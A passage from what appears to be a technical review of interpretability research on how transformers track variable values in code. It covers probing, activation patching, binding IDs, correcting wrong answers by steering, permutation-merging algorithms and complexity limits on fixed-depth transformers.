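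The account is incomplete for longer chains. On 4-hop programs, the patching signal disappears after the second position in the chain, counting from the constant, although the model answers those programs correctly. The model kept its high accuracy on chains of up to 13 hops, far beyond its training, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. Moving the digit one hop per layer between layers 6 and 9 cannot cover 13 hops, so the model must sometimes do something else. The 13-hop test may be easier than it sounds, though, because if the programs kept their 16 assignments, only three lines fall outside the chain, so there are at most three wrong digits to confuse with the right one.

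### What the failed probe rules out

Wu and colleagues also tested the table hypothesis directly. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at each line break to predict a table with 26 rows, one per letter, and 11 columns, for the ten digits and "unassigned". The probe did best at the sixth layer, where it gave the right digit for 30.87% of the assigned variables and got the whole table right in 8.90% of cases. At the other layers, it got the whole table right in 7.71% to 8.88% of cases.

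Both scores are probably weaker than they look. The first line of every program must contain a digit, and each later line has a 30% chance of containing one, so a program has on average five or six lines with digits and four or five different digits. Picking one of these digits at random would be right about 23% of the time at the end of a program, and more often after earlier lines, when fewer digits have appeared. The balancing of depths will shift these figures somewhat. The probe may therefore have done no better than the present-set baseline. The whole-table score includes line breaks that come right after the first assignment, where the table has only one entry. These make up one line break in 16, so if every line break counted equally, a probe that got only these right would score 6.25%.

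This is good evidence that the model does not keep a complete table in one vector, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. It is little evidence about a distributed table, because the probe had to find every variable at every line break and patching located the values elsewhere. A more direct test would probe the hidden state at the `b` in `q = b` for one digit, the 8, on distractor lines as well as on the queried chain.

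Probing gave a positive result on a different kind of program. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 programs that steer a robot around a small grid, and probed its hidden states while it wrote such programs. The probes predicted the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Averaged over the three features, a linear probe scored 63.2% and a larger nonlinear probe scored 82.3%. New probes trained on altered rules, such as `turnRight` moving the robot forward, scored only 53.1% (linear) and 76.1% (nonlinear), so part of the original score reflects what the model had computed. A running state is more useful in the grid world than in Wu and colleagues' programs. No instruction contains the robot's direction, and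 the result of `turnRight` depends on the previous direction, so the model can't copy the answer from the text. In Wu and colleagues' programs, every answer is a digit in the text. A model that writes a program also needs the current state to choose each instruction, while Wu and colleagues' model needs one value, once. Three features of one robot are also much less to store than the values of up to 16 variables.

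### Arithmetic waits for the query

Wu and colleagues' programs contain no arithmetic, so the model never has to produce a value that is missing from the text. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) puts arithmetic in the query. Its prompts assign numbers to variables and end with a sum such as b + 19, taken modulo 59, so results start again from 0 after 58. If b is 17, the answer is 36.

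Their transformer has two layers with one attention head each. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable in front of it and picks up the variable's name, while the `=` that ends the prompt collects the two operands. In the second layer, the `=` attends to the numbers whose names match those operands, and the feed-forward network then adds the numbers. Probes could not predict the answer from the hidden state just before that network, but they could just after it. The hidden state before the addition was nearly the same whether the prompt gave the operands as numbers or as variables. The model was 99.4% accurate on sums that had not appeared in training in any form.

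This is plain look-up, and the sum appears only at the very end. The model could not have added earlier, because no assignment in these programs contains a sum and the operands come last. A line such as `b = a + 4`, followed later by a question about `b`, would let the model compute the sum either on reading the line or on reaching the question.

LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model with 40 layers, seems to work in the same order. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of it that fetch a variable's value before the model calculates with it. Suppose a prompt sets x to 50 and y to 20 and asks for x + y. If a part of the network fetches x, replacing its output with its output from a run where x is 60 should change the answer from 70 to 80. Using its output from a run that asks for x − y should leave the answer at 70, because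 x is still 50. Davies and colleagues searched all 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward networks for a small set that meets both conditions.

Davies and colleagues found nine heads, in layers 11 to 19, and one feed-forward network, in layer 27. Replacing the outputs of these ten components changed the answer to match the new x in 84% of cases, and left it unchanged in 82% of cases when only the operation differed. The set worked about as well for multiplication, which they had left out of the search. When they searched only for components that changed the answer to match the new x, they found mostly feed-forward networks in later layers, which probably write the finished result. The model therefore seems to retrieve the value of x before doing the arithmetic.

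The experiment used just 90 test examples and scored only the first digit of each answer. Davies and colleagues also replaced only what each component adds at the last token, so the search could not have found a value the model had stored elsewhere. Even a model that keeps a table would have to copy x from somewhere, since x was a number in the prompt.

### How pretrained models connect names and values

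Any look-up needs a way to tell which value belongs to which name. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this in English text with the Pythia and LLaMA families of open models. A typical prompt says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then asks where Bob lives. They propose that the model adds the same kind of tag, which they call a binding ID, to the hidden states of a name and its attribute. For the k-th pair, with name e and attribute a, the two hidden states are

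f(e) + b(k) and g(a) + c(k)

where f(e) and g(a) represent the words themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. In the same way, a model reading code could put one tag on `b` and `8` and another on `k` and `3`.

Feng and Steinhardt could not observe a tag directly, so they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts. They then exchanged the tags of the two attributes in LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3% because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the names' tags did the same. Exchanging both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags estimated from other tasks, such as questions about coloured shapes, also worked to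 a large extent, with 71% accuracy on prompts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%.

These results fit look-up, since the value stays where the text gives it and the model finds it through its tag. They don't rule out a table, because the experiments test how the model uses stored information about a few simple, independent facts. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) adds that the hidden states encode the order in which names and attributes appear, whether or not the text connects them, and that this order affects which attribute the model retrieves. If code models rely on order in the same way, they could have trouble with a variable that receives two values, since its name and its latest value may not have the same place in the order.

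The closest evidence from code concerns types. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python with most weights fixed at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to follow. In one task, the program creates a variable named `current` as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between `.add`, which works on sets, and `+=`, which works on strings. One attention head copies the name `current` onto the token that creates the set. Later, a second head uses that name to find the token and copies its type to the end of the prompt. The name is stored beside the value, as in Exoo and colleagues' model. However, the task involves only two types and no execution, and very sparse models may tend to use simpler mechanisms than ordinary ones.

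Other studies of code have probed for facts about variables that hold however the program runs. In *Beyond Syntax* (2025), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo trained probes for variable declaration and function scope, the part of a program in which a name is valid. They report that middle layers represent these properties in much the same way across programming languages, while earlier layers process each language's syntax. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) inserted a print statement for a variable at a random place after its declaration and trained a probe to tell whether the variable was still in scope there. For instance, a variable declared inside the braces of an if-statement is out of scope after the closing brace.

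Probes for eleven variable roles in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* reached an average precision of 0.90, against 0.50 for guessing. Identifying these roles does not require a runtime value. A model could encode which names exist and what each is for, and still search the text for a variable's value each time the value is needed.

### Variables that receive a new value

Reassignment should make the two hypotheses easier to tell apart. If a program contains `b = 8` and later `b = 5`, a table has a single entry for `b`, which now holds 5. A look-up by name finds both lines and must select the later one.

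*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) measured how much harder this is. In its write-once programs, every assignment to a variable repeats the variable's initial value, so any line that mentions the variable gives the right answer. In its reassigned programs, later assignments give the variable different values, and only the last one is correct. Both versions have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same positions. The benchmark has five possible final states, so guessing scores 20%.

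Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters did well on write-once programs. On programs that reassign variables, they reached only about 90% accuracy, even in the best of six text formats, and their accuracy fell as the programs grew longer. One is a transformer, and the other is a hybrid that adds recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token. Larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on both kinds of program but failed on long programs that repeatedly update a variable using its previous value.

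The benchmark also includes smaller networks trained directly on programs with up to 256 assignments. The transformers learned both write-once programs and programs that reassign variables at these lengths. On longer programs their accuracy fell, either immediately or after about ten times the training length, depending on how they encode position. Purely recurrent networks stayed accurate on both kinds up to 64,000 assignments. This difference is consistent with transformers searching the text and recurrent networks updating a stored state. But the transformers also failed on long write-once programs, where each variable has only one value, so finding the latest value is not their only difficulty.

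These experiments scored only the models' answers, and a faulty table could produce the same errors as a faulty search. Reading the hidden states after `b = 5` could separate the two. If the model updates a table, its hidden states at later line breaks should encode 5 for `b` and no longer encode 8. If it searches the text, its hidden states would still encode 8 at the first assignment and 5 at the second, and would not need to encode which value is current at later line breaks.

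## When the answer is wrong, was the right value inside the model?

When a model answers 6 for a program that returns 5, it may never have computed the 5, or the hidden state at an intermediate layer may have contained the 5 and later layers failed to carry it to the output. The written answer is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues designed a method to tell them apart on short Python programs.

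### Availability and Readiness

Besides Value Tracking and Function Call, their benchmark has four families of programs. Computing does several steps of arithmetic, Conditional selects a branch, Loop repeats an update, and Loop-unrolled writes the same updates out line by line. Each of the six families contains 4,050 programs, 24,300 in all. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

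Each prompt is a program followed by an unfinished comment such as `# The value of result is "`. The next token the model writes is its answer. The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is the quotation mark.

They apply two tests to this hidden state after every layer. The first is the linear probe with an eleventh class for "no single digit". They train that class on programs of the same kinds whose results have several digits. If the probe picks the program's true result at some layer, the answer has reached Availability there.

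The second test measures Readiness, which is whether the model's remaining layers can turn the hidden state into the answer without the program. For a given layer, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the hidden state at the last position after that layer.
2. Start a new run on a prompt that contains only the comment, with no program.
3. After the same layer of the new run, replace the hidden state at the last position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
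4. Subtract the scores that the comment produces on its own, with no replacement.
5. Turn the result into probabilities for the ten digits and an eleventh class that pools all other tokens, and take the most probable class.

Step 4 is necessary because the comment alone makes some digits more probable than others, especially 1. The most probable digit is typically about fifteen times as probable as the least probable one. After the subtraction, a digit gets a high score only if the saved hidden state raised its score.

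The answer reaches Readiness at the first layer where the probe and the stripped run both give the true digit. Chen and colleagues call the interval between the first layer of Availability and the first layer of Readiness "Brewing". In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the 28-layer code model they studied most closely, Brewing lasts 10.7 layers on average, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the average ranges from 24% to 42% of depth.

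The order of these two landmarks is partly built into their definitions, because Readiness requires a correct probe, so it can never come first. When the researchers compared the two tests separately, the probe was right no later than the stripped run in 74.2% of cases, and the stripped run was right first in the rest.

Copied digits may also lengthen the interval, because a probe could detect a copied digit long before the model has selected it as the answer. The interval is longest for Value Tracking, at 43% of depth averaged over all models, compared with 30% to 34% for the other families.

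The second test is strict because, in a normal run, the higher layers can still look back at the program. A hidden state might fail the test only because the model would have later read more from the code. To check this, the researchers kept the full prompt but blocked attention from the comment to the program above a given layer. Accuracy by layer correlated at 0.978 with accuracy in the stripped run. With three other wordings of the comment, the correlation averaged 0.971. These checks support the overall shape of the curve, but accuracy tends to rise with depth under any such test, and two rising curves correlate strongly even when they disagree on individual programs.

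### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues sort the runs by whether they reach Readiness and what happens afterwards. The example below uses their loop, which starts with 3 and 4, swaps two variables and adds 1 four times, and returns 5. The layer numbers and probabilities are invented, for a model with layers 0 to 27.

| Outcome | Probe first right | Both tests first right | What happens next | Output |
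|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Layer 4 | Layer 14 | The 5 stays ahead | 5 |
| Overprocessed | Layer 4 | Layer 14 | The 6 overtakes the 5 in the last layers | 6 |
| Misresolved | Layer 4 | Never | Stripped runs on layers 21 to 27 give the 6 an average probability of 0.7 | 6 |
| Unresolved | Layer 4 | Never | No digit averages more than 0.3 over those layers | 4 |

The threshold between the last two outcomes, Misresolved and Unresolved, is an average probability of 0.5 in the final quarter of the layers. Moving it anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 reassigns at most 6.9% of the runs. If the probe isn't right at any layer, the run falls outside the four outcomes.

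The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent of the runs in which the probe was right at least once.

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Conditional | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loop-unrolled | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Function Call | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
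| Computing | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |

Computing and Function Call have almost the same share of Resolved runs, but their failures tend to occur at different stages. On arithmetic, the model most often fails by reaching the right digit and then losing it, while on nested functions it most often fails by never reaching Readiness. It fails less often on loops than on the same updates written out line by line.

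The paper reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered 13,035 of the 24,300 programs incorrectly. In 6,240 of these runs (48%), both tests gave the right digit at the same layer. In another 6,210 (48%), the probe was right at some layer, but the two tests were never right at the same layer. In the remaining 585 (4%), the probe was wrong at every layer.

The probe read the right value from at least one layer in over 95% of the model's errors, but it gets 28 attempts, one per layer, and a single success is enough. If each attempt were an independent guess among ten digits, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.9²⁸ of programs, which is also about 95%. The real chance rate must be lower, because neighbouring layers hold similar states and the probe can also choose an eleventh class that isn't a digit. Training the probes on shuffled labels and applying the same first-success rule would measure it. Without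 that rate, Availability on a wrong answer is weak evidence that the right value was inside the model.

Readiness is harder to reach by luck because two tests must be right at the same layer. Chen and colleagues also tried requiring the answer to stay correct for several layers in a row. Of the runs that had reached Readiness, 83.9% still did when the requirement was two layers, and 74.6% did when it was three. The Overprocessed outcome remained common, so it isn't mainly due to answers that were correct only briefly.

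### What the subtraction does to the outcomes

Of the 8,255 runs that never reached Readiness, 1,460 (17.7%) still produced the right answer, where guessing would give 10%. In Value Tracking, the share was 41.1% among runs in which the probe had been right at least once. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of these answers depended on the program in a way that the stripped run cannot reproduce. As evidence, they note that the stripped run on the last layer gave the right digit for only 28.4% of the correct answers without Readiness.

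How the method works suggests a different explanation. After the last layer there is no more attention, only a fixed normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which give the same scores for the same hidden state whatever the prompt was. Before the subtraction, the stripped run on the last layer must therefore repeat the model's own answer. If the method still gives a different digit, the cause is the subtraction or the pooling of all other tokens into one class. For example, the subtraction could penalise a correct 1.

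The subtraction can also put the right digit ahead when the model's last layer favours a wrong 1. The run then counts as having reached Readiness and lost the answer afterwards, even though there were no later layers. When the researchers repeated their analysis without the subtraction, Availability still came before Readiness in all 16 models, but the shares of the four outcomes changed. They don't say by how much, so the 48% of errors labelled Overprocessed is a rough figure.

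### Putting an earlier state back

Three interventions on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tested whether these hidden states can change what the model writes. In the first, the researchers copied states from around the first Readiness layer into the prompt `# The value of x is "` and let the model produce any token, with no subtraction. States from two to eight layers earlier gave the right answer in 3% to 18% of cases, depending on the family and the layer. States from the Readiness layer did so in 20% to 44% of cases, an average rise of 21.2 percentage points.

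Chen and colleagues point out that their definition of Readiness does not guarantee this rise. But the new prompt differs from the Readiness test's prompt only in the variable's name, so the experiment is less independent of that test than it sounds. In more than half the cases, a state that had passed the Readiness test failed to produce the answer. Many answers may pass the test only because of the subtraction.

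The second intervention addressed Overprocessed runs. The researchers took the hidden state from the first Readiness layer and mixed it into the state two layers higher in the same run:

new state = 0.7 × later state + 0.3 × earlier state

This restored the right answer in 47.8% of cases, averaged over the six families. The rate ranged from 36.7% for Function Call to 67.3% for Value Tracking, and was generally lower when the state was mixed in further up. Replacing the later state completely restored the right answer in only 10.4% of cases.

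Mixing also made some correct answers wrong. Depending on the family, 60% to 96% of Resolved runs kept their correct answer. Based on samples of 50 Overprocessed and 25 Resolved runs, the intervention would correct about 14% of all runs on Computing programs and spoil about 10%.

For Unresolved runs, the researchers took the state from the first layer where the probe was right and mixed it into a layer near the top. This corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers, while 84% to 100% of Resolved runs stayed right.

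The second and third interventions share a weakness. The researchers used the true answer to choose which state to inject, because the first Readiness layer is by definition a layer where both tests give the true digit. Even if the tests did so by luck, the state would lean towards that digit, and mixing it in would push the output the same way. A fairer control would find the first layer where both tests give the same wrong digit, inject that state, and count how often the model then outputs that digit. If wrong digits transferred just as easily, the 47.8% would show that the output is easy to push, not that the model had worked out the answer.

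Using the logit lens on 82 Overprocessed runs, Chen and colleagues also found the layer after which the wrong digit stays ahead of the right one. In 65 of the runs, this layer was between 22 and 27. They then removed the part of that layer's attention output that favoured the wrong digit over the right one. This corrected 13.4% of the answers, while removing a random direction corrected none. In the Llama and DeepSeek models, the feed-forward networks contributed more than attention to the late switch to the wrong digit. The wrong digit thus overtakes the right one late in several model families, but no one component causes this.

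### Sums that the model gets wrong

Addition gives a simpler version of the same question. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit addition problems such as 327 + 471 to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They used 800 problems, balanced so that the model got about half of them wrong, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum from the hidden state just before the answer.

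In the last layers, their best probes reached over 90% accuracy. The model got half of the sums wrong, so even if all of a probe's mistakes were on those sums, it still found the right value for at least 80% of them. The probes were also accurate over several consecutive layers, so the result does not depend on one of the 26 layers doing well by chance.

A probe that predicted a single number and rounded it to the nearest digit did poorly, but one that projected the hidden state onto a plane and read off an angle did about as well as a small neural network. This suggests that the model arranges the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0.

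The probe might have been doing the addition itself. The first digit of a sum depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. For example, 327 + 471 must start with 7, or with 8 if the tens carry over. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to read the operands' digits at layer 5, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. But probes could predict the sum well only in much later layers. If the probes were adding the operands, they should have succeeded at layer 5, where the operands were already readable.

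This is good evidence but not conclusive. Reading one digit is easier than learning to add with carries from 560 training examples, and later layers may rearrange the operands to make them easier to add before the sum exists. The researchers think the probe probably refines partial, noisy information about the result, and they do not claim that it found a clean copy of the right answer.

They also used the probes to detect mistakes. One probe predicts the model's own answer and another predicts the true one, and a disagreement signals an error. These detectors were over 90% accurate on plain sums and, without further training, about 85% accurate on single steps in word problems. Of 685 such steps, a detector flagged 200, and 178 of those were wrong. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation, it corrected at best 11.8% of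 the 178 errors. The message did not include the digit that the probe had found, so the model had to get the right answer on its own.

### Whether the output scores contain the value too

A probe that beats the model's answer may find nothing that the output scores lack, as the example with the two answers 0 and 1 showed. Ravulapalli and Chadha also state this point as an inequality. Let Z be the correct value, R the final hidden state, S the output scores for the candidates, and Ẑ the top-scoring candidate. Then

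H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the other quantity is known. Any information that the model loses on the way to its scores shows up in the first inequality. Comparing a probe with the model's answer, as Sun and colleagues did, covers both inequalities at once.

Their decoders for R and S did equally well on the errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, but after only 1,000 training steps the decoder of the scores was clearly better. Ideal decoders could not produce that early result, so the fitted decoders must have fallen well short of ideal. This also limits what we can conclude from the later tie.

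After 1,000 training steps, the right candidate ranked second in 12 of 232 errors and typically scored 2.9 points below the winner. By the end of training, it ranked second in 43 of 193 errors and the typical gap was 1.6 points, but it still ranked third or lower in most errors.

Error detection gives similar results. Ravulapalli and colleagues built a detector that uses disagreement between a probe and the model's answer. It beat the model's confidence by 0.079 AUROC, but it beat the entropy of the output scores, which requires no probe, by only 0.025, with a confidence interval that included zero.

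### Decodable values that the answer does not depend on

So far, the evidence is about whether a value is present. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a model uses such a value, on a task where the calculation can be written as a short program:

```
p = B ** D
q = N // p
y = q % B
```

The prompt gives the numbers N, B and D, and the model must output y, one digit of N in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the intermediate values p and q, which are not in the prompt, are 16 and 15, and y is 15. The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers on this task from scratch. The models correctly answered 99.83% of the test questions, which used combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

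Linear probes appeared to show the models following this program. At the token for D, a probe recovered p almost perfectly in the first layer, with an R² (the share of the variation the probe explains) of 1.00, and q two layers later, with an R² of 0.96. The answer y became readable last, at the positions where the model writes its output. A regression on the raw numbers N, B and D reached only 0.25 for p and 0.50 for q, so the inputs alone could not explain these scores.

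The same probes also did well on untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as on trained ones. For q, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. The untrained networks probably score well because their random layers mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can combine hundreds of these mixtures into a good approximation of a quotient. Probing an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control for runtime values, because neither shuffled labels nor a regression on the inputs would reveal that a probe can do well without the network being trained.

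Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D. Accuracy fell to 32% when they blocked it in every layer but stayed at 99.75% when they blocked it only in layers 4 to 9, so the important attention happens in early layers.

Next, they left the attention in place but replaced what it delivered with what it would have delivered for a second prompt. This prompt differed from the first in only one of the three numbers and always had a different answer. If the output positions were reading q from this token, changing N or B would have changed what they received and usually the model's answer. Instead, the model kept its original answer in 100% of cases when N or B differed, and gave the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases when D differed. The output positions therefore took only the value of D from this token, although a probe could read q there.

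A wider search of the attention links supports this. It found that a set of 20% of the candidate links was enough to keep accuracy at 93.4%. In this set, N, B and D travel to the output positions by mostly separate routes and come together only there. How the output positions then compute y is unknown, and they might still calculate a quotient along the way. The claim covers only the route the researchers tested, in small models trained for one task.

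The same test could apply to the five-line program. If a probe reads 7 at the `4` that ends `b = a + 4`, a researcher could replace only what later positions read from that token with what they read from it in a run where `a` is 5. If the predicted output stayed at 10, the answer would not depend on the 7 stored there.

### Steering towards the decoded value

Another way to test a decoded value is to push the model towards it. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this on lists of word pairs. When the probe's word differs from the model's answer, they change the hidden state at one layer:

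new state = h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × u

Here h is the original state, ‖h‖ is its length, and u is a unit vector pointing from the model's word towards the probe's word. The method never uses the true answer, unlike the interventions on Overprocessed and Unresolved runs.

They repeated the experiment on saved versions of Pythia-1.4B from different points in its training. Steering corrected 1.9% of the model's errors early in training and 66.8% at the end, after 143,000 steps. A push of the same size in a wrong direction corrected 7.7% at the end. After 8,000 steps, steering lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

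The growth might mean that the probe's target became more accurate, or that the model came to respond more to the push. To separate these, the researchers also steered towards the true answer:

| Pythia-1.4B, training steps | Errors | Repaired with the true answer as target | Repaired with the probe's answer as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 |

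After 1,000 steps, even pushing the hidden state toward the true answer repaired almost no errors, so the hidden state at that layer had little control over the output. By 8,000 steps, pushing toward the true answer repaired many errors, 183 more than pushing toward the probe's answer. The two pushes are identical when the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 errors, or 61% of them. In a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 74 of 321 errors after 8,000 steps and on 225 of 272 at the end. The more likely reason for the later growth in repairs is therefore that the probe's answer was right more often, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not save the individual trials needed to settle this.

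Successful steering shows only that the layer has some control over the output, and that control varies between models. It does not show that the unmodified model reads the value from that layer, because the probe supplies the target from outside. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight trained models, and accuracy rose in all of them, by 0.168 on average. Steering also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

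DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the only one of the eight models built for code, gained just 0.040. Steering it towards the true answer repaired only 18% of its errors, so even a perfect probe could not have done much better at that layer. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the decoded word into the prompt as text, and the same model's accuracy rose from 0.279 to 0.687. That gain is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the probe was right on only 14% of this model's errors. At that rate, correct words from the probe could add at most about 10 percentage points, so the larger gain needs an independent check.

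## How many execution steps could one forward pass carry out?

A model may also answer wrongly because it runs out of layers. Each layer can use only what the layer below it produced. If every step of a program depends on the result of the previous step, and the model works out one step per layer, then a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B can execute at most 28 steps in a forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because information can pass from one position to another only by moving up a layer. The actual limit is probably lower, since the first layers have to process the code and the last ones produce the answer.

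This limit applies to a model that follows the steps in order. Some programs allow a much shorter route.

### Merging steps in pairs

The program below swaps the values of four variables eight times.

```
a, b, c, d = 1, 2, 3, 4
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
c, d = d, c
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
a, d = d, a
c, d = d, c
a, c = c, a
```

Each swap is a permutation (a rearrangement) of the four values and can be written as four digits. The first swap, 2134, gives `a` the second variable's value and `b` the first's, and leaves `c` and `d` unchanged.

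Two permutations merge into one by reading the digits of the second as positions in the first. The second swap, 1324, picks out the first, third, second and fourth digits of the first swap, 2134, which gives 2314. This single rule has the same effect as both swaps. Merging is associative, so the grouping of the swaps does not matter, although their order does. A model can therefore merge swaps 1 and 2 at the same time as swaps 3 and 4, then combine the two results.

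| Round | Permutations left, in program order |
|---|---|
| Start | 2134, 1324, 1243, 2134, 1324, 4231, 1243, 3214 |
| 1 | 2314, 2143, 4321, 4213 |
| 2 | 3241, 1342 |
| 3 | 3412 |

After three rounds, the model has computed the variables' final values of 3, 4, 1 and 2, the same result as running the eight lines in order. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps, rounded up, so 100 swaps take 7 rounds and 1,000 take 10.

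Merging also changes what a probe can find. The 1342 in round 2 is the combined effect of the last four swaps, and the variables never hold 1, 3, 4 and 2 during the run. A probe at the end of the prompt could therefore find no trace of the program state after the sixth swap, even though the model was executing the program correctly.

### What trained models learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which method transformers learn on problems of this kind. Their inputs were sequences of 100 permutations of either three objects, which have 6 possible arrangements, or five objects, which have 120. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with 12 layers, and trained it further to give the arrangement after every permutation. They generated a million sequences for each task and kept a tenth for analysis.

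They considered four algorithms and worked out what a linear probe for the current arrangement should find in each case.

| Algorithm | Method | Arrangements a probe can read, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one permutation per layer | Rises by the same amount each layer |
| Parallel | Handles the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers | Reaches all of them after those layers |
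| Associative | Merges neighbouring results | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity first, then merges to get the rest | Doubles, with parity readable early |

The parity of an arrangement is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. A model can easily compute it without following the sequence, by counting the odd permutations and checking whether the count is odd. Knowing the parity rules out half of the arrangements, which leaves 3 of 6 or 60 of 120.

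Activation patching gives a second way to tell the algorithms apart. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the answer. At one layer, they then restored the original hidden states at all positions up to a chosen point. In the eight-swap program, restoring the first position is enough to recover the original answer before any merging. After rounds 1, 2 and 3, the information the answer needs about the first swap is at the second, fourth and eighth positions, so the restored stretch must reach that far. Its length doubles with each layer, whereas under the sequential algorithm it would grow by one position per layer.

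All the models in these analyses matched either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and the probing and patching results always agreed on which. None showed signs of the sequential algorithm, which a 12-layer model could not use on 100 permutations. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. With three objects, the clearest of these heads did so at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

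Both the associative and the parity-associative models stayed accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the associative models tended to generalise to longer sequences. The parity-associative models lost the exact arrangement first and still got its parity right on somewhat longer sequences.

Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, since models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different ones. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch. The researchers could also steer a model towards the parity-associative algorithm by training it on parity first.

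Li and colleagues say that a model using one of these algorithms must show the matching probing and patching patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the model uses it. The models were also trained directly on permutations, with the correct arrangement supplied after every step, so the results don't show that a model trained on ordinary code would merge the swaps in a Python program.

### Proofs and conjectures

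Complexity theory gives limits that hold whatever a transformer's parameters are. The relevant class is TC⁰, the set of problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates with fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input size. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of its inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ without writing intermediate steps. Their proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far beyond what is practical.

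Proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve a particular problem usually requires an unproved conjecture. A second class, NC¹, allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. It contains all of TC⁰, and most researchers expect it to contain more, but nobody has proved that it does. Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot track five swapped variables at every program length, unless the two classes are the same.

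*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. The number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the input length, because it can merge steps in the way described above. A fixed number of layers is enough at any length for "solvable" automata, which break down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. Swapping three or four variables is solvable, but swapping five isn't, so longer versions of the four-variable program could in principle run in a fixed number of layers instead of needing more rounds of merging.

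Each written step adds a forward pass, which increases what a transformer can do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the size of this increase in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Their positive results use an idealised transformer with slightly nonstandard attention and normalisation. The table lists the main results from these papers.

| Transformer | Result | Unproved assumption |
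|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers, no written steps | Solves only problems in TC⁰ | None |
| Fixed layers, no written steps | Cannot track five swapped objects at every length | TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Fixed layers, no written steps | Can simulate any solvable automaton | None |
| Layers grow with the logarithm of the length | Can simulate any finite automaton | None |
| Written steps grow with the logarithm of the length | Cannot decide whether one node of a directed graph can reach another | The classes L and NL differ |
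| Written steps grow in proportion to the length | Can simulate any finite automaton | None |
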